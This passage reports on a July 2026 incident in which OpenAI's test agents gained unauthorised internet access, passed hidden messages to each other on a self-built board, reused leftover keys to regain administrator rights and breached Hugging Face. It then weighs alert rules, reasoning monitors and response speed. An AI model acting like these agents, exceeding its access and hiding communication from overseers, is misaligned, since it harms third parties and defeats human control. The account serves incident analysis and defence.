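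The clean-up in early July was incomplete. OpenAI closed the flaw that the agents had used, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The people leading the response did not realize that the agents had been passing messages to one another. Within a day of the tests resuming, agents found another way to the internet, and they soon built a new message board.

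Leftover secrets also let agents back in after the Hugging Face attack had ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to regain administrator rights. Some of the agents in the attack ran on a model that had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. Deleting the messages could not remove anything the model had learned from them, a problem that does not arise with human intruders. By 23 July OpenAI had restricted access to that family of models, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main one involved.

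Responders began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine. Hugging Face had disclosed its incident three days earlier, but OpenAI had no sign yet that the two incidents were related.

OpenAI discovered the connection almost by accident. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them, according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which recounts OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. A shared list of stolen credentials or suspicious addresses on 16 July could have revealed the connection four days earlier, but sharing one widely would also have shown an unknown attacker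 what the defenders knew.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for doubtful alerts. Responders should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is extending software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. OpenAI is also working on a veto arrangement, in which software would end a test if nobody answers.

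A low bar for pausing makes sense here because wrongly pausing a test wastes little more than computing time. The rule might still not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the staff on call had an explanation for the alert and might have dismissed it as a false alarm within the half hour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this claim after learning what to look for, so it is weaker evidence than catching a new kind of misbehaviour would be.

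### Whether the attack was too fast to stop

Hugging Face says the attack ran at "machine speed" and that defenders need AI to keep pace. HiddenLayer estimates that a human team would have spread the same work over weeks or months. OpenAI concluded at Black Hat that automated defence has to catch up with what its models can do in an attack. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, draws the opposite lesson from the same talk, arguing from the dates that the attack was not too fast to stop and blaming people for failing to control the agents.

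The dates on OpenAI's side support WeLiveSecurity. The agents first got unauthorised internet access 46 days before the first leak at Hugging Face. Staff did not need a faster tool to act on the alert of 27 June, because they had already investigated it and could have ended the test.

Whether people could have kept up with the attack on Hugging Face depends on what the defenders had to do. On Saturday the agents carried out one recovered action every 11 seconds on average. Five people who each read one action a minute would have fallen behind, even without breaks. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. Following the attack in detail as it happened would have required software.

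A responder could have stopped the intrusion without following every step. Suppose an alert had woken one at 16:07 on Saturday, when the agents ran their first command. With half an hour to get to a computer and an hour to check the evidence, the responder could have disconnected the dataset-processing servers at 17:37. That is more than two hours before the agents controlled a whole machine and five hours before they obtained the credential for several clusters. Some users would have lost a service for the weekend, a small loss compared with a rebuild.

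Kaspersky adds that some ransomware groups compromise a company within hours without any AI. In its view and Recorded Future's, AI changed how little effort an attacker needs to try something. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but each failed attempt took the agents almost no effort. A human intruder would have had to choose a few leads to follow, and might never have tried the ones that worked.

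How much time the defenders had also depended on the agents' goal. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline and noticed that the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud service as a simulated run. A criminal with the same credential at 22:43 on Saturday could have started erasing or encrypting data that night, more than a day and a half before containment on Monday afternoon.
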